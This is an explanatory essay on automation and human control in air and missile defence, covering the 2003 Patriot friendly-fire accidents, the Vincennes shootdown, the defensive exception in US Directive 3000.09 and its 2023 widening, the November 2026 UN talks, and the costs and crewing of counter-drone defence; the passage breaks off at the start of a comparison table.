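In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how soldiers could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He brought in Hawley's team to find out how the Army had got into this position.

Hawley concluded that the crews' job had changed "by degrees" from operating the system to watching it operate, as the Army added automation to deal with harder threats. People find it hard to stay alert when nothing happens for hours, and someone who has not been following events closely needs time to understand them before stepping in. The soldiers were also supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but the Army had never checked whether they could.

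Several tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army did not fully fix the problem or tell the crews about it. Instead, it taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills" instead of judgement. A crew could complete every drill correctly and still not know when to doubt the classification on the screen. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

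Two other reviews support Hawley's account, which matters because he had predicted trouble in 1992 and may have fitted the accidents to his theory. The British board also criticised training that told crews to trust the system. The Defense Science Board task force reached a similar view and finished its work in June 2004, before Hawley's team briefed its findings that October. Hawley still thinks that defending against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles requires automation, and that crews can trust a machine too little as well as too much.

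### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

In the best-known Aegis accident, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending.

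One likely reason is that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have seen an aircraft coming down. The captain did not know about the change, and a senior officer who could have checked the altitude did not.

The crew also expected an attack. After the attack on the Stark the year before, the Navy had given captains more freedom to fire first. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings, probably because its pilot was not listening to those channels, and the crew took its silence as a sign of hostility. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides had the same radar data but held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

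The Vincennes crew misread correct data, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification. Requiring a person in the loop would not have prevented the Vincennes accident, because a person was already in the loop. More automation might not have prevented it either, since Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. The Navy spent seven years studying the human factors and redesigned the displays.

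### What the Army and Air Force changed

The first reaction to the Patriot accidents was to pull back from automation. By July 2003 an Army briefing was recommending manual operation and urging commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The term probably meant batteries operating alone, like the one that hit the Tornado. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists some of the technical changes that also followed.

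| Change | Intended effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby, after the Tornado | Give commanders a second look | The F/A-18 accident |
| Air Force approval for every launch, after the F/A-18 | Take the decision away from Patriot crews, even in self-defence | Still in place in 2017 |
| Satellite radios and better classification software | Give crews a fuller and more accurate picture | Shots at friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in a later test |
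| A larger command post for each battalion | Stop relying on two people in a van | Part of the same test |
| Training based on the 2003 accidents | Teach crews to question the computer | Training had not become much longer by 2017 |

The most drastic change required Patriot units to get Air Force approval before firing, even in self-defence. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone could get that approval, so the rule more or less took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, so it never became clear how much the rule weakened the defence.

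The accidents slowed the delegation of firing decisions and redirected some engineering work towards helping operators understand what they were seeing. The reason for the automatic mode, the speed of ballistic missiles, remained. Training and staffing changed much less than Hawley wanted. Software was easier to improve than crew training because, by his account, the Army had a formal process for making developers fix faulty equipment but none for making its training commands fix bad training.

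Identification is still a problem. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed another aircraft, as Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos*. The Navy blamed misidentification under pressure, poor data links and a watch team that did not catch the mistake, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. According to one account of the investigation, the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. Much of this is similar to what the British board found about the Tornado.

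### How practice could set a norm

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts see these accidents as part of a longer change in what people expect human operators to do. As well as cataloguing 28 air defence systems, they studied five failures: the two Patriot accidents and the shooting down of Iran Air 655 and two other airliners. A Buk missile system destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in 2020, killing 176.

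Bode and Watts conclude that human control over such weapons has become "meaningless" in two senses. Operators often lack the time and understanding to deliberate over a particular target. And as engineers automate more tasks, the phrase "human control" comes to mean less. A state can truthfully say that a human is in control even when that person has only ten seconds to make a decision from a screen full of symbols.

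Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, had already proposed that norms, or shared understandings of what is appropriate, can grow out of what organisations do every day. Scholars usually study norms that emerge from open argument, such as those about nuclear weapons. In the process Bode and Huelss describe, a military automates a task because that is quicker, then writes procedures and trains people around the new arrangement. After some years this becomes the normal way to do the job, and it affects ideas about what is morally and legally acceptable. By the time diplomats discuss how much human control a weapon needs, many states already own weapons designed around a particular level of control.

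On this view, the human role can shrink without anyone arguing for it or even wanting it. Bode and Watts therefore think governments should examine existing practice openly and write minimum conditions into law. Operators would need to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the machine's conclusion. The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions.

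### The objections, and the record of 2003

Bode and Huelss developed the argument in a 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*. Commander Jason Highley of the US Navy, who reviewed it in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, thinks the air defence cases do not support its conclusion. He argues that human failure was the root cause of all five, so they might even be a reason for more automation. He also doubts that these systems are really autonomous, since people write their rules in advance and can switch off the automatic mode at any time. He objects, too, that Bode and Huelss chose five failures and ignored far more numerous successes.

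His first objection fits the Vincennes, where the captain of the Sides made a better decision with the same data. It fits the Tornado poorly, because the Patriot crew followed its training and the rules of engagement, and Central Command found no negligence. One can still call the accident a human failure, because people wrote the broad classification criteria and designed the training. But every software error is a human failure in that sense, so this hardly supports giving software more to do.

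The second objection is correct about the Tornado because, according to the British report, the crew launched the missile. But it is less damaging than Highley supposes, since Bode and Watts can accept that a person made the decision and still object that the person had little basis for it. If Hawley's account is right, the F/A-18 is a harder case for Highley, because an officer who could have switched off the automatic mode either did not know that it was on or had forgotten.

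Highley's strongest point is that a study of failures cannot show how often operators fail, and leaves out the occasions when someone noticed a mistake and held fire. But the successes he has in mind are mostly interceptions, and destroying nine missiles does not show that crews could recognise a friendly aircraft. Isolation may also have mattered as much as automation in the accidents. The Patriot battery that hit the Tornado had poor communications, the Buk launcher was apparently operating without its usual command vehicle, and the Iranian crew could not reach its superiors.

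The 2003 record also counts against the claim that nobody debated the human role. The Army and the Defense Science Board both did, and the Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire. Bode and Watts acknowledge some tactical changes but say these never led to a more basic reassessment of whether to keep adding automation. That seems fair, because the debate was about how to make Patriot work better. It was also mostly among specialists, since the full reports of the Army's inquiries and the Defense Science Board are classified. The theory of Bode and Huelss closely fits the gradual change in the crews' job, but it fits the 1991 switch to automatic less well, because the Army had a specific military reason for the switch and reversed its own written guidance.

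### From air defence to other weapons

*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) extends the argument to loitering munitions, such as the radar-hunting Harpy, and to AI systems that help staff choose targets. Bode finds that in both, as in air defence, a human remains involved but is less and less able to judge. Many loitering munitions seem to have a dormant ability to attack without approval. The maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 advertised an autonomous mode. After a UN panel reported in 2021 that the drone had attacked people in Libya by itself, the company insisted that an operator performs every mission.

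Bode says that this norm arose unintentionally, and she wants governments to decide deliberately what each person's job in the process is. That would be a good idea even if she were wrong about the norm's origins. A staff officer who approves targets to protect civilians needs different information, and more time, than one whose job is to stop a malfunctioning weapon.

Her evidence that air defence caused the later changes is weaker. She shows that people accepted limited human control in three areas, but not that acceptance in one led to acceptance in the others. The anti-personnel loitering munitions that she and Watts examined can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours, so their designers cannot justify automatic fire on the grounds used for ships, which had only a few seconds to respond. The designers may have copied an accepted standard of human control, or they may have wanted a weapon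 that, like the V2U, can keep working without a radio link.

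## Rules that make exceptions for defence: the US directive and the UN talks

Bode wants governments to decide openly what people must do when a machine selects targets. The US Department of Defense has had a written policy on this since 2012, Directive 3000.09, which it revised in 2023. Both versions require a special review by senior officials for most new autonomous weapons but exempt certain defensive ones. Militaries rarely reveal how their crews use automatic settings, but comparing the two public texts shows that the exception for defence has grown. The exempt weapons may now protect more things and be located in more places, but they may not shoot at a wider range of targets.

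### The exception of 2012

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it entered service. They had to check that commanders could exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and that lawyers had reviewed the weapon. They also had to check that it would finish its engagements in the time its users intended or, if it could not, stop or get an operator's input.

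An autonomous weapon could skip this senior review if it met all of these conditions:

- A human supervised it.
- It did not select humans as targets.
- It provided local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks.
- It defended either a manned installation or the manned vehicle, ship or aircraft that carried it.

These conditions fit Phalanx, C-RAM and Trophy so closely that the drafters probably had such weapons in mind. The conditions also reflect the usual reasons for letting a machine fire on its own. In a time-critical attack, nobody has time to approve each shot, and a delay may kill any people on board. If the defence is local, the supervisor is probably close enough to see what is happening and shut the weapon down.

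Aegis fits the exception less well. Read literally, "onboard defense" means a ship defending itself, which doesn't cover a destroyer that shoots down a missile heading for a nearby carrier. This made no practical difference to Aegis, which had been at sea for decades, but a new weapon for the same job might have needed the review.

Two other groups of weapons were also exempt from it. One was semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. The other was autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it. Weapons in this second group did not have to be defensive or supervised.

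The directive never banned any type of autonomous weapon. Even one that searches for and attacks people without supervision could in principle go ahead if the senior officials approved it. The exception therefore mainly determines who must approve a weapon, and how early, rather than what the United States may build.

### What the 2023 version added

A 2017 amendment only updated titles and references, according to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The 2023 revision changed the exception for defence.

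| Condition for skipping senior review | 2012 | 2023 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the weapon protects | Crewed installations and platforms | Also uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations | Wider |
| Where the weapon is | On the platform, or defending an installation locally | Also elsewhere, connected by a network | Wider |
| When it may act | Against time-critical or saturation attacks | The same for crewed sites, but no such limit for uncrewed vehicles | Wider |
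| What it may target | Anything except humans | Materiel only | Same or slightly narrower |
| How it may respond | By intercepting attacks | The same for crewed sites, but only "defending" for uncrewed vehicles | Possibly wider |
| Supervision | Required | Required | Same |

Materiel is, roughly, military equipment. That includes crewed boats and aircraft, so the 2023 wording still allows attacks on targets with people inside. Like the 2012 wording, though, it rules out a sentry gun that picks out individual soldiers.

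#### Defence by network

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive still describes the exempt defence of crewed sites as "local", but it no longer requires the weapon to be at the installation or on the ship it protects. It sets no maximum distance, so a missile battery could defend a base in another valley, and one ship could defend another.

This is widening by area, which grows with the square of the radius. A circle with a radius of 50 km covers about 1,100 times as much ground as one with a radius of 1.5 km, the effective range of Phalanx. A weapon defending the larger circle will usually have to distinguish missiles from many more friendly and civilian aircraft. As with Patriot in 2003, more aircraft mean more accidents unless the error rate falls.

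Still, the change may not have altered much in practice. Ships had defended each other with Aegis for decades, and the Pentagon may simply have changed its rule to match what its forces already did. That would fit Bode and Huelss's theory that norms grow out of practice, and it would mean that the exception grew because of practices older than it.

#### Weapons that defend drones

The clause on uncrewed vehicles is a larger departure. In 2012, an automatic gun on a Navy robot patrol boat would have needed senior review because the boat has no crew. Since 2023, it has been exempt if an operator supervises it and it fires only at materiel. The attack need not be time-critical or large, and the clause does not include the word "local".

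Much of the original justification does not apply here. If the gun fails to fire, the Navy loses a boat but no sailors. The supervisor may be hundreds of kilometres away, and an enemy may jam the radio link. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A gun that kept firing after losing its link would be hard to reconcile with that definition, but the directive does not specify what the gun should do when the link is lost.

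The 2012 text addressed lost communications only for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Designers had to make sure that such a weapon would not start choosing its own targets if the link failed. The 2023 version drops that requirement but partly keeps its purpose, because a weapon now qualifies for the semi-autonomous exception only if it has no mode in which its designers intend it to act autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed would have such a mode, so it would need senior review unless another exception applied, such as the one for defending drones.

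The clause also leaves out the word "intercept". A weapon that protects a crewed ship is exempt from senior review only if it is stopping an attack, whereas one that protects a robot boat has to be "defending" it, and someone could argue that this includes destroying the launcher on the shore. There is no sign that the drafters intended this, and commanders would still have to follow their rules of engagement. But the wording leaves more room for counter-attack than the rule for crewed ships.

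The uncrewed clause is better evidence for the causal claim than the order in which weapons appeared. The Pentagon took an exception written for guns on crewed ships and applied the same idea, supervised defence against objects, to exempt a new group of weapons. But there is no known case of a weapon that went ahead because of the new clause and would otherwise have been delayed or refused.

### Cyberspace, and a loop that the directive does not require

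Neither version of the directive applies to autonomous cyberspace capabilities. This exclusion is broader than the exception for defence. A gun exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's standards for testing and human judgement, but a cyber program does not have to meet any of them, whether it blocks intrusions or breaks into an attacker's computers to disable them. Other laws and orders govern American cyber operations, but a cyber defence could expand from blocking intrusions to hacking back without triggering the directive's senior review.

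Officials have also described the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Defense Department official said the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require an operator in the loop. It does not define "appropriate", and a captain who writes Aegis's rules weeks before a fight could well meet the standard. It also has a category, the operator-supervised weapon, for machines that fire without anyone's approval.

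The official may have meant only that some person is always responsible for a weapon. That is a much weaker assurance, and it would have been true of the Patriot battery that destroyed Lieutenant White's F/A-18. The April 2026 targeting doctrine, by contrast, suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", as NDTV reported. Nothing in Directive 3000.09 would rule them out.

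### What exempt weapons still have to pass

Pentagon officials played down the 2023 revision. Michael Horowitz, who had studied autonomous weapons with Scharre before joining the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not change the approval requirements and that senior officials still made the decisions. Another official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, the website of a Pentagon manufacturing programme. Critics disagreed about how much the revision mattered. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) wrote that it seemed designed to make it easier to bring such weapons into the arsenal. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the new directive inadequate but agreed with the officials that it did not radically change the old one.

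Horowitz was right about the weapons that go to review. They still need approval twice from officials of about the same rank, although the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs has replaced the chairman. But the change is more than a clarification for the gun on the robot boat, which used to need that approval and now does not.

The officials have a better argument in what the directive still demands of exempt weapons. The armed service that buys one must:

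- design it so that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force
- test its hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts
- have lawyers review it for consistency with the law of war
- train its operators and give them clear controls for turning it on and off
- test it again after significant changes.

Anyone who uses the weapon must also obey the law of war. A regional commander who wants to use it for something outside the exception must first get the senior approval that the exception had waived.

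Some of the 2023 changes tightened the rules. Weapons must now keep their engagements within an intended geographic area as well as an intended time. Acquisition rules must also require officials to document their reasons for treating a weapon as exempt, normally before development and again before fielding. If the services follow these rules, an exempt weapon mainly skips review by people outside the service that wants it.

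That second opinion could matter a great deal. Army tests had revealed Patriot's misclassification problem before 2003, but nobody with enough authority insisted on a fix. The 2023 senior review includes a check on whether a weapon's design and planned use together account for risks to things that are not targets. An official who had checked this for Patriot might have noticed that its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a Tornado. The general rules for exempt weapons also require measures against unintended engagements, but they are less explicit about this risk.

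Recent evidence suggests that some Pentagon projects do not follow rules of this kind. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The principles also come from a memo and are less binding than the directive. The survey therefore cannot show how many exempt weapons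 break the rules, but it does weaken the assumption that a written standard is enough.

Legal review is also getting faster for some defensive weapons. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

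#### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the Pentagon relies on the exception. According to Breaking Defense, when campaigners asked in January 2023 how the Pentagon had used the senior review, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons, though they had been clearer in 2019. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that by October 2023 it had become something like standard practice not to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

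The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text expressly excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 text drops that wording, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews and the waiver does not cover it, so the practical difference may be small.

Congress has since passed a law that requires the secretary of defense to report any waiver to its defence committees within 30 days. The notice must include the reasons for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. But an exempt weapon doesn't need a waiver, so the secretary doesn't have to report it under this law. For example, the secretary would have to report an emergency waiver for an attack drone, but not an exempt gun for robot boats.

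### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. NSPM-11 also requires a review of the directive every year. The 2012 directive was not substantially revised for more than ten years, but with yearly reviews the exception for defence could be widened or narrowed much more often.

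As of early December 2026, no updated text seems to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest one that outsiders can examine. A newer version may still exist, since the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the White House promised a classified annex in its memorandum.

The memorandum contains nothing specific about defensive weapons, so it gives little indication of whether the exception will grow. It generally favours speed. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI, and an extra senior review is an obvious candidate. But they must also keep AI systems reliable and controllable, and commanders remain accountable for them. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which a weapon with a human on the loop could meet. An update that closely followed the memorandum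 could make the level of supervision used for a ship's gun the standard for a much wider range of weapons, although the memorandum does not call for this.

The definition of a weapon may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security favours updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. If the Pentagon adopted the CSIS proposal, more software might need senior review, including programs that direct many weapons at once. Developers would then have a stronger reason to describe such software as defensive.

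### The Red Cross's limits and the weapons that already exist

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restrict the rest, as Anews reported in November 2026. In 2021, the ICRC proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use the weapons, for example only where there are no civilians. It also wanted people to supervise the weapons and be able to turn them off in time.

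Existing defences already meet many of these limits.

| Limit | How existing defences meet it | Where they may not |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | They mostly fire at missiles, rockets and shells | Some can also engage boats or aircraft with people inside |
| Duration | Each engagement lasts seconds | A gun at a base may stay switched on day and night |
| Area | A gun reaches only a short distance | Aegis and Patriot missiles reach much further |
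| Supervision | Crews can switch the system off | Nobody can stop the first shot of a tank's active protection |
| No civilians nearby | Warships often fight in open sea | Iron Dome protects cities, and airliners cross the Persian Gulf |

The ICRC wants people to be able to foresee what a weapon will hit, and missile defences work well when their users can do that. Phalanx in the open sea would probably need few changes under a treaty that required this. Patriot as used in 2003 would have been less likely to comply, since its users did not foresee that it would misclassify an aircraft as a missile.

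The 2012 US exception was closer to the ICRC's list than the 2023 version is. It ruled out human targets, required supervision, and limited the weapon to local defence during an urgent attack. The 2023 version kept the first two conditions but loosened the limits on place and time. This suggests that a rule against targeting people may be easier to maintain than limits on where and how long a weapon may operate, though two versions of one country's policy are not enough to establish this.

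The UN experts' draft contains similar limits. It does not exempt missile defence as a category, so an automatic gun used for missile defence would count as an autonomous weapon that states could keep using within those limits. The draft leaves room to add a defensive exception later, but the experts have not written one.

### What states decided in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Supporters of a treaty hoped the conference would settle that question.

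Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

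The compromise gives the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said that this would help determine which weapons states should ban and which they could permit under regulation. Missile defence is likely to come up in that discussion because many states have it.

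Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, as Anews reported. The two forums differ mostly in procedure. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, while the Geneva talks need the agreement of the countries that have invested most in these weapons.

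### Would an exception for defence help a treaty?

The argument for an exception is that it would make agreement easier. Many countries, including all three opponents named in reports from Geneva, have automatic air defences, and few would give up a weapon that stops a missile seconds before it hits a ship. If a treaty seemed to threaten these weapons, even governments that worried about attack drones would have reason to vote against it. An explicit exception would remove that reason and let negotiators concentrate on weapons that hunt people or roam over large areas.

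It would also reflect a distinction that campaigners themselves have drawn, including Human Rights Watch in its review of the 2012 directive. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others, Anews reported. Those rules could still allow a supervised gun that fires only at missiles.

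But an exception may well fail to win over the main opponents. They objected to binding rules, and have given no public sign that they would accept them if missile defence were exempt. The United States already exempts defensive weapons from its own senior review and still opposed the proposal in Geneva. An exception might do more to reassure undecided states, which would help more in the General Assembly than in Geneva.

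The argument against an exception is that "defence" can cover too much. A drone that waits over a border to destroy any vehicle that crosses it is defending the border. A Harpy that destroys radars is, in a sense, defending the aircraft that later fly past them. Governments also usually describe their wars as defensive. If a treaty excused every weapon with a defensive purpose, the most important decisions would depend on how each government described its own weapons. Inspectors could not easily check those descriptions, because the same drone may be used for defence or attack.

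Such an exception would also exempt many of the weapons with the worst known accidents. Air defences shot down the three airliners that Bode and Watts studied, killing 764 people. These accidents happened partly because states have used air defences so widely and for so long. People also took part in the decisions to fire, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered these cases. Still, nothing in this record suggests that a defensive purpose makes a weapon safe for civilians.

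The American directive shows how such an exception can grow from protecting people against urgent attacks to protecting machines against any attack. A treaty would be harder to amend than a Pentagon directive, especially if amendments required consensus. But governments can interpret a word more broadly without amending the text, and "defence" is easier to reinterpret than a limit on targets, distance or time.

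A treaty could avoid much of this problem by protecting missile defences without mentioning defence. It could allow supervised weapons that fire only at uncrewed munitions, close to what they protect and for a limited time. This would cover Phalanx's main job but not the drone over the border. The experts' draft and the American text of 2012 are both nearer to this approach than to an exception for defence. However, some existing weapons would fall outside the permission. Phalanx, for example, could no longer fire automatically at crewed boats. States with long-range air defences would also want a generous definition of "close".

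## Counter-drone weapons: how cost, numbers and faster buying favour automation

The American exception of 2012 covered attacks that leave no time to decide, which is the main problem with anti-ship missiles, and attacks that bring too many weapons at once, which is the main problem with cheap attack drones. The best-known is the Shahed, a propeller-driven flying bomb that Iran designed and Russia now builds too. A person can chase one with a remote-controlled drone because it is slow, but Russia launched more than 41,500 of them at Ukraine in the first seven months of 2026, compared with about 2,800 in the whole of 2023, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026).

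Drone attacks can also go on for hours and hit many places. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran, Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles at the Gulf states, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026). A researcher told Breaking Defense (2026) that all members of the Gulf Cooperation Council came under attack within 24 hours. At the front in Ukraine, Russia used 1,609 smaller attack drones on 30 October alone, according to Ukrainian figures in Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). A city may have to keep its defences ready every night, as a base under mortar fire does.

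### The price of stopping a drone

Suppose an attacker launches 100 Shaheds. They cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, according to Monocle's *Iran wants a war of attrition. Can the Gulf keep up?*, so the attack costs $2 million to $5 million. The cost of destroying them all is

cost = number of drones × price of one shot ÷ chance that a shot succeeds

CSIS reports that Ukrainian officials put the success rate of their interceptor drones at more than 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, a defender needs about 167 interceptors to stop 100 drones.

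| What the defender fires | Price of one shot | Cost of destroying 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | About $4 million | $400 million |
| Air-to-air missile from an F-16 | About $1 million | $100 million |
| Fast interceptor drone, for jet-powered attackers | $20,000–70,000 | $3.3–11.7 million |
| Ordinary interceptor drone | $2,000–4,000 | $0.33–0.67 million |
| Laser | About 20 cents of electricity | About $20 |

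CSIS gives the prices of the Patriot and the ordinary interceptor drone. The prices of the air-to-air missile and the fast interceptor drone are Euronews figures, reported in Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*. The assumed hit rate is 100 per cent in the missile rows and 60 per cent in both interceptor-drone rows.

The laser row is a rough estimate. Claire Barrett reported in Military Times that Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of Epirus, an American maker of directed-energy weapons, promises a "very low cost per shot" but gives no figure. A 20-kilowatt laser held on a target for ten seconds delivers 200 kilojoules. If it turns a quarter of its electricity into light, it uses 0.22 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 20 cents at a dollar per kilowatt-hour. Buying the laser costs far more. If it cost $10 million and destroyed 1,000 drones before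 it wore out, the purchase would add $10,000 for each drone destroyed.

The Patriot row is a worst case. Globes' *מדינות המפרץ פועלות נגד הזמן במאמץ להדוף את מתקפות איראן* reported in the first days of the war that Gulf states were firing Patriots at Shaheds, and quoted analysts who expected them to stop. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* describes Patriot as generally reserved for ballistic and cruise missiles. Both could be right if the Gulf states began rationing Patriots between the two reports.

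Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United Arab Emirates spent $20 to $28 for every dollar that Iran spent on drones, according to Verkkouutiset's *Iran virittää drooneillaan ansan*. She assumed 541 drones at Monocle's prices and 506 interceptions at $500,000 to $1.5 million each. Those assumptions allow a wider range, from about $9 per dollar with the most expensive drones and cheapest interceptors to about $70 with the cheapest drones and most expensive interceptors. Even the lowest figure favours Iran, but the Emirates also used fighters and attack helicopters, so they probably did not fire a missile at every drone.

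These ratios leave out the value of what the missile protects. A $4 million missile that saves a refinery may be well worth its price. The supply of interceptors is a tighter limit than money. Lockheed Martin built 620 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, according to Globes. Iran launched more drones than that on 1 March. By September the war had used up as much as two-thirds of America's missile interceptors, according to a Congressional Budget Office analysis reported in *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (Oliverio, 2026).

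Cheap interceptor drones relieve this shortage but create a shortage of pilots. Unlike a Patriot missile, which steers itself, an ordinary interceptor drone needs a pilot for the whole flight, and each pilot can handle only one interception at a time. SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, says it can make 50,000 interceptors a month and that training enough pilots is the harder problem, according to a New York Times report reposted by JL (2026), in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. The cost of missiles therefore favours automation indirectly, by making defenders depend on cheaper weapons that need more pilots.

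### How many drones one crew can handle

The number of people a defence needs at any moment is roughly

people = drones arriving per minute × minutes of attention each one takes

If a pilot spends ten minutes flying each interception, and someone who only checks and approves it needs ten seconds, the approver can handle 60 interceptions in the time the pilot flies one. Both times are assumptions, but with moderately different ones the approver would still handle far more.

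| Attack | Drones per minute | Pilots needed | Approvers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, average day in late November: 273 in 24 hours | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| The Gulf, 1 March: 867 in 24 hours | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.10 |
| Hypothetical: 2,000 in 10 hours | 3.3 | 33 | 0.6 |
| Hypothetical: 1,000 in one hour | 17 | 167 | 2.8 |

The Ukrainian average comes from UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Real crews have to be larger than the table suggests, because drones arrive in bunches, some interceptors miss and people need sleep. Defending many sites at once also requires pilots within reach of each one, unless they can fly the interceptors remotely from one centre, as some Ukrainian pilots now do from Kyiv.

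In the most extreme row, letting software fly the interceptors would cut the number of people needed from 167 to about three. Letting it also approve the targets would cut only those three. The number of drones is therefore a strong reason to automate the flying but a weak reason to remove human approval. DroneXL (2026) asked whether a human could stay in the loop on a night with 2,000 drones. On these assumptions, a few people could keep up with the approvals.

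But ten seconds may be too short for a meaningful decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and got it wrong. At a minute per approval, the last row would require 17 people, which a country defending its cities could still manage.

Speed is a better argument for removing approval, because extra staff do not help if the drone has gone before anyone can decide. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 flies at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). Katola (2026) reported in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster drones can cut the time Ukraine's mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

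This applies mainly to guns at close range. A radar on a 20-metre mast can detect a drone flying at 100 metres from about 60 km away, by the horizon formula used earlier for ships, if no hills or buildings block its view. The drone needs six and a half minutes to cover that distance at 550 km/h. Launching an interceptor on the radar's first warning leaves time for approval, but relying on a gun beside the target may not.

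### What Ukraine has automated

Three Ukrainian interceptors divide the work between people and software differently.

| Step | P1-SUN Long (SkyFall) | MaXon's interceptor | LITAVR (F-Drones) |
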